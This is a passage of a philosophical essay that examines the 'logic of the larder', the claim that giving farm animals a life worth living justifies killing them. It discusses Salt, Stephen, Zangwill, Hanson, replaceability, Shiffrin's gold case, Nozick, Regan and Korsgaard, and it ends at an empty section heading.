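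But people do not waive their rights just because an arrangement passes the test. Suppose Omelas has 100,000 citizens. A chooser who wants the best average prospects might accept one chance in 100,000 of being the child in the cellar, while a very cautious chooser would refuse. If the citizens had really drawn lots, the loser would at least have agreed to the risk. The child never agreed to a draw, and nobody can answer its pleas by saying that an impartial person would have taken the chance. The same is true of an animal on the farm, even if a chooser who might otherwise never have existed would have picked the farm.

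A vote for the sanctuary also does not show that the farm wrongs its animals. The animals would not have existed without the farm, which raises the non-identity problem, the puzzle of how an act can be wrong when those it seems to harm have lives worth living and would not have existed without it. The choosers cannot settle whether existence is a benefit that makes up for an early death, because whoever sets up the veil must decide how to count never existing before the choosers can choose.

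## The view that a life worth living is fair payment

Whether never existing counts as a loss also matters in arguments that don't use the veil of ignorance. A farmer who thinks it is a loss can argue that he has already given his pig its whole life and gets its meat in return.

### The pig's good bargain

This defence of meat eating became popular in Victorian arguments about vegetarianism. In *Natural Rights* (1895), the philosopher D. G. Ritchie repeated a saying that there would be no pigs if all the world were Jews. He then asked whether a vegetarian world would have any sheep or cattle, well cared for and safe from starvation. He was answering Henry Salt, an English campaigner who had published *Animals' Rights* three years earlier.

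Ritchie did not claim that the sheep would have agreed. In the same book he considers the idea that children, who never asked to be born, have a right to the kind of life they would have consented to accept. He thinks this test is unworkable because, however much we improve the world, some people will still wish they had never been born. His case for eating sheep therefore has to depend on what the sheep gain.

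Leslie Stephen made this case in *Social Rights and Duties* (1896): "The pig has a stronger interest than any one in the demand for bacon." Stephen writes that the pig gets a good sty, plenty of food, and a superior race of beings to look after his health, though they may make him a little too fat for comfort. He concludes that the pig "makes a good bargain of it", even though he dies early in exchange.

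Stephen made the remark about pigs in an essay on evolution, and he did not mean that they had agreed to anything. He argues in the essay that species depend on one another as well as compete. If wolves ate every sheep, the wolves would die out too. Humans can see that they depend on sheep, so they keep flocks instead of killing every sheep. Stephen calls such relationships "tacit alliances" and says they imply no goodwill on either side.

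In 1898 the surgeon Sir Henry Thompson added that breeding animals for food gives life to millions of creatures, who live more comfortably than wild animals, and that a meat eater may take conscientious pleasure in this. Salt quotes him in *The Sanctity of Life* (1898), one of several replies he wrote to the argument over nearly thirty years. In *The Humanities of Diet* (1914) he called it the logic of the larder, a name philosophers still use. He also wrote a comic sketch, *The Dilemma of the Dean*, in which a deputation of unborn pigs visits a clergyman to ask what he meant by saying that a pig would prefer its fate to not existing.

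### A shopper's choice and a duty to eat sheep

In *Why Meat is Moral, and Veggies are Immoral*, the economist Robin Hanson (2002) applies the argument to grocery shopping. He points out that the pig on the shelf is already dead. Farmers will kill their grown pigs whatever the shopper buys, but if people buy more pork, farmers will breed more pigs. If people buy asparagus instead, he says, the land will grow asparagus rather than go back to wilderness. The shopper therefore helps decide whether some future pigs will live for a while and then die, or never live at all. Hanson thinks it is good to create people who will eventually die, provided their lives are worth living, and he says the same about pigs.

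Hanson judges that most farm animals have lives worth living, because they prefer living to dying and do not want to commit suicide. This is weak evidence, since a pig presumably cannot form the idea of ending its life, and an animal in constant pain will still run from danger. Hanson advises anyone who doubts him to visit a farm, but a visitor would draw different conclusions from a hillside flock and a shed of caged hens. He mentions the objection that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences, but does not answer it, because he is writing for people who judge an action by how much good it does for others.

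The philosopher Nick Zangwill, whose version Hoel came across in print, argued in 2021 that eating meat is a duty. His argument has six steps:

1. The pleasures of conscious animals matter morally, as well as their pains.
2. Some farm animals, such as the sheep that graze outdoors in New Zealand, have good lives overall, even if they suffer somewhat at the end.
3. These animals exist in such numbers only because people eat them. If nobody did, farmers would stop breeding them.
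4. So the practice of eating them has long benefited the animals as well as people.
5. A history of mutual benefit creates duties. For example, parents' past care for a child gives the grown child a duty to look after them in old age.
6. People who have inherited this practice therefore have a duty to continue it, by killing and eating the animals.

Step 5 separates Zangwill from Hanson. Zangwill does not tell people to produce as much happiness as they can, so he does not have to conclude, as Hoel's critics said Hoel must, that farmers should breed as many animals as possible. He thinks the duty comes from the history between people and a particular kind of animal, so a history with chickens gives nobody a duty to eat ducks. If creatures on Mars would benefit from our eating them, doing so would be praiseworthy but not a duty. He allows that people and animals might have been right to make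 a contract, but he thinks the actual history justifies the practice without one, so he does not rely on hypothetical consent.

The duty is also weaker than it sounds, because it falls on people collectively, other duties can outweigh it, and it covers only animals with good lives. Zangwill estimates that these animals account for around 5 percent of meat production or more. Kappes (2022), in *Feeding Trolls*, objects that this figure needs more evidence, and that such a hedged conclusion cannot support Zangwill's charge that vegans are "selfish free riders". On Zangwill's figures, his argument may give vegans no reason to eat most of the meat in the shops.

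Kappes also asks why the good farms should count as a separate practice. If the practice is meat eating as a whole, most of the animals in it probably have miserable lives, and by the same appeal to history, people should stop eating meat. If the practice is living with animals to everyone's benefit, people could continue it by keeping pets. Zangwill needs a description of the practice that excludes both factory farming and pet keeping, and Kappes finds that Zangwill has not justified one.

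### One pig in place of another

In *The Philosopher and the Pig* (1896), Salt imagines Stephen stopping at a butcher's window to congratulate a pig's carcass. Stephen reasons that he benefited this pig by eating its predecessor, and that he will benefit a pig not yet born by eating this one. Salt was making fun of him, but some utilitarians have since defended a very similar idea. Peter Singer discusses it as the replaceability argument in *Taking Life* (National Humanities Center, 2011). On this argument, meat eaters make up for the loss they inflict on one animal by benefiting the next, as long as the next one's life is as pleasant as the rest of the first one's would have been.

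Suppose a farm has room for one pig at a time. A pig could live there for 12 years, each worth 1 to it. If the farmer lets the first pig live out its life, the total is 12. If he kills it painlessly at four and replaces it with a second pig and then a third, each of which also lives for four years, the total is still 3 × 4 = 12, even though the first pig has lost eight years.

In *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, Delon (2016) distinguishes two readings of this result. On the first, each pig is better off with a short, happy life than with no life. On the second, each pig's death may still be a loss to that pig, but the world is no worse. The philosopher R. M. Hare took the first view in "Why I Am Only a Demi-Vegetarian", where he held that a happy life, even a short one, is better for an animal than no life at all.

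Singer's version is closer to the second. He applies it only to animals that are conscious but have no conception of themselves, because a self-aware animal has preferences about its own future that another animal's happiness cannot satisfy. Singer sided with Salt in *Animal Liberation* (1975) but later changed his mind. Knowingly creating a miserable being seems bad, and he finds it hard to explain why creating a happy one would not be good.

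The second reading gives up the idea of payment. Suppose the first pig's four years were wretched, worth −1 each, and the other two pigs each had four years worth 2 each. The total would still be −4 + 8 + 8 = 12, although the first pig got only misery and an early death. Stephen's essay shows how this reasoning can be applied to people. He asks whether America should contain "a million red men or sixty millions of civilised whites". He calls the methods Europeans used against Native Americans detestable, but adds that everyone who lived there a hundred years earlier would have been dead by the time he wrote anyway. That is true, but the later millions did not compensate the people they replaced.

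### Whether existence can be a gain

Thompson wrote that people almost universally accept life as a precious heritage. Salt replied that nobody can accept what they had no chance to refuse. He also argued that comparing existence with non-existence is confused. We can say that an existing animal is happy or unhappy, but we can say nothing about the condition of an animal that does not exist, so we cannot say that never existing would be worse. In *Benevolence to the Non-Existent*, a letter to the *Spectator*, he quoted Arthur Conan Doyle's claim that a violent death is presumably better than never existing "from their (the animals') point of view", although an animal has no point of view before it exists.

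In his later essay *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (1923), Salt finds the same objection in Lucretius, whose poem also contains the old story that animals came to people for protection. Lucretius says that anyone who has been born will want to stay alive as long as pleasure lasts, but asks how never having been born could harm anyone.

Salt was probably right about the comparison. Like McMahan, Bykvist argues in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence* that nobody is better off for having been created. He adds that never existing has no value for anyone, not even a neutral one. If so, Hare was wrong to say that a short life is better for an animal than none. But Bykvist and McMahan both allow that by creating someone we can create things that are good for them. So the farmer can still make the more modest claim that his pig's life was good for the pig.

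Tatjana Višak denies him even that, because she does not think that coming into existence benefits an animal. In *Killing Happy Animals* (2013) she argues that utilitarians can avoid replaceability by adopting prior existence utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism counts the welfare of everyone who will exist as a result of a choice, while the prior existence version counts only the welfare of those who exist already or will exist whatever we choose. The second and third pigs will exist only if the farmer kills the first, so their welfare is not counted. That leaves the eight years that the first pig would lose, which weigh against killing it.

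A theory that ignores the happiness of possible animals seems to have to ignore their misery too. A blog post, *It's Good To Create Happy People*, imagines a machine that spawns babies over a furnace. The babies would not otherwise have existed, so the machine does not make them worse off, but running it is obviously wrong. The same problem led Singer to change his mind.

One answer is that the two cases differ in whether anyone exists to object. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a button that would create a woman called Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, without making anyone else worse off. If you don't press it, nothing can be said against your choice from Eve's point of view, whereas plenty can be said from the point of view of a drowning stranger you fail to rescue. If the button would instead give Eve 60 years of agony, pressing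 it would create someone with a complaint.

Andy Lamey defends a related principle in *The Logic of the Larder* (2019), a chapter of his book *Duty and the Beast*. He holds that an outcome is morally good only if failing to bring it about would be bad for someone. By "morally good" he means that we ought to bring it about or would deserve credit for doing so. No sheep suffers because a farmer decides not to breed it, so the farmer earns no moral credit for its existence. The principle limits only what counts as good, so Lamey can still condemn the furnace machine. But it also seems to imply that if humanity were about to die out painlessly, there would be nothing good about creating another happy generation for its own sake, which many people find hard to believe.

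Zangwill replies instead that the existence of a happy sheep can simply be good, without being good for the sheep or for anyone else. This avoids Salt's comparison, but it does not support the farmer's claim to have paid the sheep, because a good that is not good for the sheep cannot compensate it.

Whether a life worth living is fair payment is still an open question. Heikkinen notes in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy that utilitarians need not accept that existence is a benefit. Heikkinen also notes that McMahan, who considered and rejected the larder argument, later admitted in an interview that he still had doubts. The least controversial concession to the farmer is that a pig with a life worth living has had something good.

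### Wild animals and other uses of the land

Even people who think it is good to create happy animals may not have a reason to eat meat. In a 2005 paper, Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan argued that many farm animals probably have lives not worth living, and that others take up land where a significant number of wild animals would have lived. They added that people could bring many more animals into existence by using the resources that go into animal products in other ways.

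Suppose, to take invented figures, that a hectare of pasture supports 10 sheep, and that if the farmer left, scrub would grow there and support 200 mice, voles and small birds. A shopper who buys lamb to increase the number of animals would be adding 10 and removing 200. Even if a sheep's life contains more good than a vole's, it would have to contain at least 20 times as much to make up for the loss. If she only wanted there to be more happy animals, she could spend the money on keeping many guinea pigs instead.

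Hanson would dispute the example. He thinks buying less meat changes what farmers grow much more than how much land they use, partly because land can also produce things like ethanol. He also says that farms support more "higher" animals, such as pigs and cows, per hectare than wild land does. Both points may be right in some places. But animal products generally need more land than plant foods, so a large change in diet could free some land. Salt similarly observed in 1898 that land used for grain and fruit can feed far more humans than land used for cattle.

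The argument about wild animals also assumes that their lives are worth living. Carl Shulman (2013) notes in *Vegan advocacy and pessimism about wild animal welfare* that some animal advocates instead think wild animals' lives are so bad overall that the suffering of farm animals is small in comparison. If they are right, pasture that displaces wild animals prevents suffering, and spreading veganism would greatly increase it, at least in the short term. EA Forum's *Logic of the larder* says this is partly why some advocates prefer to campaign for more humane slaughter rather than changes in diet.

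More recent work gives reason to count wild animals for more, but it doesn't settle whether their lives are good or bad. *Three preconditions for helping wild animals at scale* points out that fish and invertebrates are among the most abundant wild animals, and that recent reviews rate many of them as more likely to be sentient than people commonly believe. If insects and worms count even a little, they are so numerous that their welfare could outweigh that of the sheep and voles combined. The answer would then depend mainly on whether an insect's life is worth living, which nobody knows.

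This has little effect on Zangwill's argument, because he bases the duty on a shared history, not on total welfare. It does affect Hanson's, and that of anyone else who says that eating meat makes the world better by adding happy lives. But even if pasture prevented a vast amount of insect suffering, that would not benefit the animals grazing on it, so it would not be payment to them.

### From gain to killing

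Even if a pig's life was good for it and this counts as a gain, the farmer still has to show that the gain permits him to kill the pig.

Salt thought that if a life worth living were fair payment for harm, far too much would be permitted. Fox-hunters said that foxes would have died out in England if hunters had not preserved them. Vivisectors said much the same about the animals they bred for experiments. In an 1883 parliamentary debate on pigeon-shooting, Sir Herbert Maxwell argued that a "blue rock", a kind of pigeon, would rather live and be shot at than not live at all. W. E. Forster answered that the House had to consider a blue rock in existence, not a blue rock before existence. Salt also pointed out that slave-breeders had always used this argument, and that it would excuse parents for any ill-treatment of their children, who owe them their lives.

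A defender can reject some of these comparisons because a guinea pig that lives for a few hours in agony has not had a life worth living, and many slaves have not had one either. Prindle Institute (2022), which also uses the example of breeding people for slavery, adds that a defender might point to the cognitive differences between humans and animals.

The case of parents is harder to dismiss, because most children do have lives worth living. Kreutz, in *No, We Don't Owe It To The Animals to Eat Them*, asks whether parents may slaughter the children they deliberately created. He also imagines someone who breeds puppies for firewood, gives them a good life by a puppy's standards, and then pushes them into the furnace. One of his readers responds by asking whether murder victims should never have been born, and whether Kreutz would choose no life over one that ended in murder at 35. Most people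 would probably choose the 35 years, but the fact that the victim's life was worth living doesn't excuse the murderer, even if he is also the victim's father.

Another reader of Kreutz's post points out a third option, which is to create the animal and not kill it. The farmer may answer that he could not afford this, and for the farm as a whole that may be true. It explains why he would not have bred the pig if he had not meant to sell it. But on the morning of the slaughter the pig already exists, and its past pleasures are the same whether he kills it or not.

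The farmer could say that the pig has already received a life worth living and now owes him its side of the bargain. Salt's pig tells the philosopher that nobody consulted it about coming into the world, "nor did I purchase life on condition of my own butchery". The farmer decided both what the pig would receive and what it would owe, much like the man who weeded a garden without asking and then demanded $25. He also demands the same return however much he gave. If any life worth living is enough, a pig whose life was barely worth living owes as much as one that had years of sunshine and good food, and nobody would call those terms fair in an ordinary exchange.

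Zangwill argues that an animal should accept its slaughter because it would otherwise be a free rider. He imagines that an animal miraculously gains the power to reason and speak for one hour, and uses it to protest. He would reply that it has enjoyed a life that exists only because people eat animals like it, and that if it escapes, it undermines a practice that would give life to others. He compares its position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by cheating but all do worse if everyone cheats. People who avoid their taxes are in the same position, because they too would suffer if nobody paid.

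The comparison does not work for the animals on a farm. If they all escaped slaughter and someone went on feeding them, every one of them would be better off. The only possible losers would be the animals that nobody would then breed, and by Salt's and Bykvist's reasoning, those animals would not be worse off. The farm animals' situation is more like a chain of generations, in which each animal owes its life to the deaths of earlier ones and is supposed to die for the sake of later ones. Even among humans, it is doubtful that someone could have a duty to die so that strangers can come into existence. An ordinary sheep, which never gets its hour of reason, has no duties and so cannot shirk one.

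Zangwill also compares the animal's death to the punishment of Socrates, who thought he should accept a death sentence from Athens because the city had benefited him. But Socrates also argued that he had chosen to stay in Athens when he was free to leave with his property if he disliked its laws, a choice no farm animal has had.

Zangwill gives two reasons why his argument would not allow people to eat humans. The first is that no group of humans owes its existence to being eaten. That is true, but Hoel's captives would owe their existence to being eaten, and it is hard to believe that this would permit the aliens to eat them. The second is that humans have special rights, based on their rationality, which would protect them even if they had benefited. This is much more plausible, but it means that a good life is not enough to justify killing. Zangwill must also show that the sheep has no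 right of its own that would protect it despite the benefit.

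## The view that neither rescue nor benefit buys a right to harm

If the sheep does have such a right, the farmer must argue that the good years he gave it cancelled that right. Philosophers who defend rights deny that a benefactor can cancel a right on his own authority. The same issue arises between adults who understand every term of a deal, and American judges once had to settle it in a case about whale oil.

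### A wreck near the Bering Strait

In August 1849 the whaling ship *Richmond* ran onto rocks in fog near the Bering Strait, with its hold almost full after three years at sea. The crew got ashore, but the coast was barren, winter was at most twenty days away, and the nearest safe port was in Hawaii, five thousand miles off. Over the next few days three other whalers arrived, all with room for more oil. The *Richmond*'s captain asked his brother, who captained the first of them, to take the crew aboard, and told him to help himself to the oil. Another captain would take oil only if there was an auction, so the captains posted notices and held one. The brother bid a dollar a barrel and the others 75 cents, the wreck went for five dollars, and no money changed hands.

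The *Richmond*'s owners later sued the owners of two of the ships. In *Jones et al. v. The Richmond*, a federal district court in New York upheld the sale as a case of extreme necessity, but the U.S. Supreme Court held it void in *Post v. Jones* (1856). The justices said that a captain may sell his cargo in an emergency, but that this rule was meant for places with money and competing buyers. In this sale, "one party had absolute power and the other no choice but submission". They did not ask whether the captain was ill or under his brother's influence, because they thought the sale void even if he was neither.

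The buyers argued, as a defender of a survival bargain would, that the sale was better for everyone than a total loss. The Court objected that this argument would justify every sale to a rescuer. The buyers also said they had owed the owners nothing. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's official report, their lawyer argued that people have a natural duty to save lives, but not property.

The Court still gave the rescuers half of what they had saved, valued at the first safe port, and payment for carrying the owners' half on to New York. It also said that courts would enforce a rescue contract if the rescuer had not used his position to extract unreasonable terms. Similarly, the IMO's *International Convention on Salvage*, adopted in 1989, allows a contract to be annulled or modified if it was made under the influence of danger and its terms are inequitable.

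A rescuer can earn a reward, but the other side's desperation does not determine its size. The judges were dividing up oil, and nobody had demanded a sailor's life as payment. If the lawyer was right that people have a duty to save lives, the superior species in Alfino's village is in a worse position than the whalers, because it demands lives in return for help that it may already owe if it can easily spare the food.

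### Agreeing under someone else's threat

In *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, Enoch (2024) tries to solve the puzzle of why a threat invalidates some agreements but not others. If Badguy threatens to beat up Goodguy unless Goodguy pays him, and Goodguy pays, Badguy has no right to the money. But if Badguy simply threatens a beating and Goodguy hires a bodyguard, the bodyguard has earned his fee, even though Goodguy would never have hired him without the threat.

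Enoch's solution is that people always consent to one thing rather than another. Goodguy agreed to pay Badguy rather than take a beating, but not rather than keep his money and be left alone. Which comparison matters depends on what he was already entitled to, and from whom. He was entitled to have Badguy leave him alone, so his agreement gives Badguy no right to the money. He was not entitled to free protection from the bodyguard, who may treat the threat as part of the circumstances, like an approaching flood, and charge for protection. But if the bodyguard is secretly working with Badguy, Goodguy is entitled to be left alone by both of them, and the bodyguard has no more right to the fee than Badguy has to the ransom.

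Hyams (2011), in *When Consent Doesn't Work*, imagines that I push you down a hole, then offer to lower a rope for a million pounds. Your agreement to pay seems worthless. Hyams points out that a bad choice on your part cannot explain this, since paying may be your best option. He looks for the explanation in corrective justice, which concerns the gains and losses people cause by violating rights.

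Hoel's aliens, like the man who pushed you, put their captives in danger, so they cannot count keeping them alive as a favour. The village case is harder because it depends on whether the villagers have a claim on the species for food. If they have none, the relevant comparison may be the one they made when they agreed, between giving up their elders and starving. If they have a claim to food on decent terms, they never consented to give up their elders instead of receiving what they were owed. Similarly, the whalers in *Post v. Jones* had not caused the wreck, but the Court still held that the owners were entitled to better terms than the auction gave them.

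Enoch is writing about people who do agree to something. A pig has not agreed to slaughter over any alternative, so only the part of Enoch's account about what one party may already claim from another applies here. A farmer may rightly say that he protects his hens from foxes he did not create, but if breeders have made the hens too heavy to fly to a branch, people in his trade have helped create their need for protection.

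### Exploitation that leaves both sides better off

Sweatshop workers may be better off with the job than without it, and they may have chosen it sensibly. Enoch says that some of them validly consent to work there rather than be unemployed, but not rather than live in a fairer world economy. The more complicit a buyer of the goods is in the system that keeps the workers poor, the less he can appeal to their consent.

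The philosopher Alan Wertheimer raised a difficulty about such cases. If an employer has no duty to hire anyone and may leave the workers with nothing, how can it be worse to offer them a bad job that they want? A farmer can ask the same question. He need not breed a pig at all, so how can it be worse to breed one, look after it well throughout its short life and then kill it?

One reply is that some duties begin only when a person takes something on. Nobody has to adopt a particular child, but anyone who does must feed it, and can't excuse failing to do so by saying that he could have left the child in a worse orphanage. Being free to do nothing doesn't make it permissible to do anything that is better than nothing. This refutes the general principle behind the farmer's question, but it doesn't show that the farmer has wronged the pig, because adoptive parents owe these duties to someone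 who already has rights. A defender of farming can accept all of this about the orphan and deny that the pig has such rights.

In *The Ethics of Ideal Animal Farming*, Savid (2024) argues that even a farm that causes no suffering can wrong its animals, because it exploits beings that cannot consent. Lack of consent alone seems too broad a test. By that standard, someone who trains a guide dog and gives it a long, happy life might be as guilty as someone who raises calves for veal. Whether a farmer wrongs an animal must also depend on what the farmer does to it.

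### Gold from the sky

In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin distinguishes between two reasons a benefactor might give for hurting someone, that he was rescuing them or that he was giving them a benefit. She imagines a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortable. He may not visit them and cannot communicate with them, so he makes a hundred cubes of gold, each worth $5 million, and drops them from a plane. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm.

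The injured man, whom Shiffrin calls Unlucky, keeps the gold and admits he is better off overall. He is even glad, in some ways, that it happened. But he isn't sure he would have agreed to the risk beforehand, and Shiffrin thinks he has a complaint that the gold does not remove. By contrast, a rescuer who has to break an unconscious woman's arm to pull her out of danger has done nothing wrong, although he too broke an arm without asking.

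Shiffrin explains the difference by the kind of gain. It can be permissible to harm someone without her consent to save her from a greater harm, but not to give her what Shiffrin calls a pure benefit, a good that does not also remove or prevent a harm. Adding up gains and losses cannot explain the difference, since Unlucky may have gained a great deal.

Some cases strain this distinction. Parents make children sit through dull piano lessons, and few people think this is acceptable only if it protects the children from some danger. Perhaps the lessons are too slight a burden to count as harm, or perhaps parents have an authority that the man in the plane lacks. Shiffrin's own application of the distinction is also more radical than many readers will like. Having a child exposes it to serious burdens that it cannot agree to and saves it from nothing, so she concludes that procreation is never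 a morally simple matter, though she stops short of condemning it. Someone who finds nothing questionable about having children has a reason to doubt the distinction.

The gold case can be applied to farming, though, without going so far. A shepherd who breaks a ewe's leg while dragging her out of a bog resembles the rescuer. A farmer who breeds a lamb saves it from nothing, so at most he gives it a pure benefit. His gift is also complete before the slaughter begins, whereas the gift and injury from the man in the plane arrived together by accident. A closer match would be a man who delivered the gold safely, then came back four years later to break Unlucky's arm because he wanted something that only a broken arm could provide. Hardly anyone would think the gold was relevant to whether he could break the arm.

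### What creators may do

In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick considers the claim that animals benefit from the practice of eating them. He asks whether, if people lost their taste for meat, those who care about animals should force themselves to keep eating it.

Nozick then applies the argument to people. He imagines a world where overpopulation has led every couple to accept a limit on the number of their children. One couple who have reached the limit propose to have another child and dispose of it at the age of three, or twenty-three, perhaps by eating it. They point out that the child will not exist otherwise. Nozick answers that once a person exists, his creators may not treat him in just any way that leaves his existence "a net plus". He has claims even against people who created him in order to violate those claims. Salt had made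 a similar reply about slave-breeders, and the philosopher Gregory Kavka later imagined a couple who conceive a child in order to sell it as a slave.

The couple might add that they would never have had the child otherwise, as the farmer says of his pig. Nozick mentions a system that would allow parents to do whatever they insisted on as a condition of having a child, so long as the child was still better off than if it had never been born. He thinks the moral objections would be worth pursuing, but does not pursue them. One objection is that the system would give the most protection to children whose parents wanted them anyway. A couple who would have a child only if they could eat it would gain a permission that kinder parents lacked, just by being harder to persuade.

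Nozick says that animals, too, may have claims once they exist, though perhaps weaker ones than people have. His example shows that creating a being in order to violate its claim does not remove the claim. The example does not settle whether a pig has a claim not to be killed.

### Regan on animals as resources

The American philosopher Tom Regan (1985) argues in *The Case for Animal Rights* that the fundamental wrong in farming animals is regarding them as resources that exist for us. Suffering, in his view, makes farming worse but is not the fundamental wrong. A calf raised for veal is still a resource even if it has straw, space and companions, so Regan wants to end commercial animal farming altogether.

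Regan reaches this view by criticizing utilitarianism. Utilitarians, he says, treat individuals like cups that hold sweet or bitter liquid, and value the liquid but not the cup. He imagines that he has a rich, sour-tempered aunt, Bea, who wants to go on living. If he killed her for the money he is due to inherit and gave a large sum to a children's hospital, total satisfaction might well rise. He argues that killing her would still be wrong because she has inherent value, which does not depend on how useful, talented or happy she is. Everyone who has inherent value has it equally, and has a right not to be treated as a mere resource.

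In the preface to a later edition of his book of the same title, Regan (2004) describes the beings he has in mind as "subjects-of-a-life", who perceive, want, remember and anticipate things, and to whom it matters how their lives go. He confines his main argument to mentally normal mammals aged a year or more. He does this to avoid disputes about borderline cases, not to exclude all other beings, and he came to think that birds qualify too. The restriction is awkward for an argument about farming, because farmers kill most pigs and lambs before they are a year old. But a six-month-old pig already remembers where its food comes from and squeals when separated from its companions, so the argument probably applies to it.

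A larger gap is that Regan says benefits to others cannot justify intentionally harming a subject-of-a-life, while the defender of a survival bargain appeals to a benefit to the animal itself. Aunt Bea's case does not quite answer that appeal, since Regan gives her nothing. Suppose he had paid for her heart operation ten years earlier, when she would otherwise have died. She would owe those ten years to him, but he still would not be justified in killing her for the money. She never accepted the operation on those terms, and if she had any debt to him, she could not have been expected to give up her life to settle it. This version answers the defender, provided that the animal has the same kind of right as Aunt Bea.

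Regan's view allows some sacrifices of animals. If a lifeboat is overloaded, he would let the survivors throw a dog overboard to save a human life. Peter Singer objects that he should then also accept experiments on a sick dog to save people with the same disease. Regan replies that nobody is in the lifeboat because someone violated their rights, whereas a laboratory dog is in danger only because people have put it there to use it. Like Hyams's hole, the reply depends on who made the danger. It counts against the farmer as much as against the experimenter, because the farmer sends the pig to slaughter.

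### Korsgaard on ends in themselves

Regan posits inherent value as part of the best theory, while Korsgaard tries to derive the standing of animals from what people already assume about themselves. She starts from Kant's ban on treating anyone as a mere means. Buying bread from a baker does not violate this ban, because he agrees to the sale and gains from it. In *The philosophical necessity of animal rights* (Prospect, 2018), Korsgaard adds a condition to the test of possible consent. For a use to treat an individual as a mere means, it must also be contrary to that individual's own good.

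Kant himself did not extend this protection to animals. Korsgaard (2012) reports in *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights* that he called them "mere means" and "instruments". He thought that only rational beings, who can ask whether they have good reason to do what they feel like doing, are ends in themselves. Korsgaard accepts that only rational beings can have duties, but she thinks that duties can also be owed to animals.

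1. When I choose to pursue something, I treat it as worth pursuing, and as something that other people have reason to respect.
2. Usually my only ground for this is that it is good for me. I want to eat, to avoid pain and to be with my friends.
3. So I take it that what is good for me matters because I am a being for whom things can be good or bad.
4. Animals are also beings for whom things can be good or bad.
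5. So I am committed to treating what is good for them as mattering too.

Step 3 is the most open to objection. A traditional Kantian will say that my ends matter because I chose them rationally, and that a pig's wants have no authority just because the pig has them. Korsgaard can answer that I object to pain because it hurts, not only because it insults my powers of choice. This answer is persuasive about pain, but it less clearly covers a painless death, which is bad for an animal only if the life it loses would have been good for it. Most people think their own deaths would be bad for that reason, and the comparative definition of harm gives the same result for a healthy pig.

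Consent is little help as a test with animals, so the condition about an individual's own good has to distinguish vaccination from slaughter. Vaccinating a ewe serves her good, but killing her while she is healthy does not, even if the shepherd has fed her for many winters. Korsgaard also disagrees with Regan here. She thinks using animals for wool and eggs might be permissible, whereas he would abolish even commercial farms that supplied nothing else.

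### Limits that protect only persons

Many people think such limits protect only persons, meaning beings who can reflect and govern their own lives, and that we should just weigh benefits against harms when dealing with animals. Nozick calls a position like this "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". In his version, nobody may sacrifice a human for the benefit of others, but people may sacrifice animals if the total benefit exceeds the loss. The position has some appeal because it would be surprising if nothing fell between stones, which have no claims on us, and persons, who have very strict ones. Animals seem the obvious candidates for that middle position.

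Even this position would not permit all farming. The benefit must be greater than the loss, and Nozick believed that the extra pleasure Americans got from eating meat did not justify killing animals for it. He asks whether you could swing a baseball bat for exercise if doing so would smash a cow's head. Most people would choose a less enjoyable exercise instead, such as touching their toes.

Nozick comes to think the position is too harsh on animals. It seems to forbid causing one person slight discomfort to save 10,000 animals from agony. It would also let people sacrifice animals almost without limit if they always gained hugely from doing so. He also wonders whether it would be all right to breed natural slaves who were content with their lot, and whether that is what domestication was.

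Psychologists have since tested whether ordinary people think this way. In *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (2021), Lucius Caviola and colleagues ran ten studies with 4,662 participants, asking whether it was permissible to harm a few individuals to save a larger number of the same kind. Participants were more willing to allow this when all the individuals were animals than when all were humans, partly because they thought animals suffer less and have simpler minds. But the gap remained when the researchers described the animals as having greater capacities for thought and suffering than some of the humans. Participants were most reluctant to harm humans, then dogs, then chimpanzees, then pigs.

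That order is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are responding to intelligence, since a chimpanzee's mind is much more like ours than a dog's is. The studies also do little to support farming. Participants were judging harm to a few animals that would save more animals, which is a far more important purpose than producing food, and a widespread attitude may be a prejudice. The results do suggest that philosophers who defend the attitude by citing human rationality are not describing what produces it.

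### Humans with similar capacities

Regan argues that a being can have rights even if it cannot reason about what it ought to do. Some humans lack this ability, and some of them will never have it. They still have rights, since anyone who tortured a small child would wrong the child and not just its parents. So the fact that a pig lacks the ability does not show that it has no right to life.

The argument works equally well against other abilities, such as using language or planning a career, provided that some humans lack them. But, as Nozick notes of all arguments from consistency, it shows that two views conflict without showing which to give up. A person could decide that the pig has stronger rights than he had thought, or that some humans have weaker ones.

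The philosopher R. G. Frey takes the second course. Regan quotes him as denying that the life of a severely mentally disabled human, or of someone with advanced dementia, is as valuable as that of a normal adult. Regan answers that Frey has confused how well a life is going with the value of the individual living it. A woman with severe depression may have a much worse life than her neighbour, but that does not make it less wrong to use her as a resource. This is a fair reply to Frey's wording, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that individuals have a value apart from what their lives contain, as Frey, a committed utilitarian, does.

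Most defenders of farming would rather protect all humans and find another ground for doing so. Carruthers appeals to social stability, but the philosopher Carl Cohen argues that humans are the kind of being that can normally reason morally, and that a man who cannot do so still belongs to that kind. This matches how people talk about disability, since we think the man has missed out on something but do not think that of a pig. But it is odd for the way anyone may treat him to depend on the abilities of other individuals. If a single pig were born able to reason and plead for its life, Cohen's argument would seem to leave it unprotected, and hardly anyone would accept that.

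Others appeal to the special ties among human beings, which they compare to family ties. Such ties can explain why a mother may feed her own child before a stranger's, but they do not usually explain why she may kill the stranger's child, and the farmer needs a justification for killing.

The most plausible difference may be one of degree. Regan thinks that death is a greater loss to a normal human than to a dog, which is why he lets the dog go overboard. Someone could hold that the right not to be killed grows stronger as a being has more to lose, so that a pig has a real right but a weaker one than an adult human. A starving family might then be permitted to kill the pig, while a shopper with plenty of other food would need a better reason than the taste of bacon. But if what a being has to lose depends on its mental capacities, the man who has never been able to understand a deal has no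 more to lose than an animal with a mind like his. Giving him the full protection of a person and the animal less would then require a reason other than their mental capacities.

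## Whether a being can complain of an act it owes its existence to

A pig's right to life, whatever its strength, is a right against those who would kill it. It is harder to object on the pig's behalf to the act that led to its birth, because without that act there would have been no pig. This is existence-dependence, which means that a being would never have existed without the act or practice that also harms it. Philosophers have studied this difficulty mostly in the case of future people.

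### Three claims that cannot all be true

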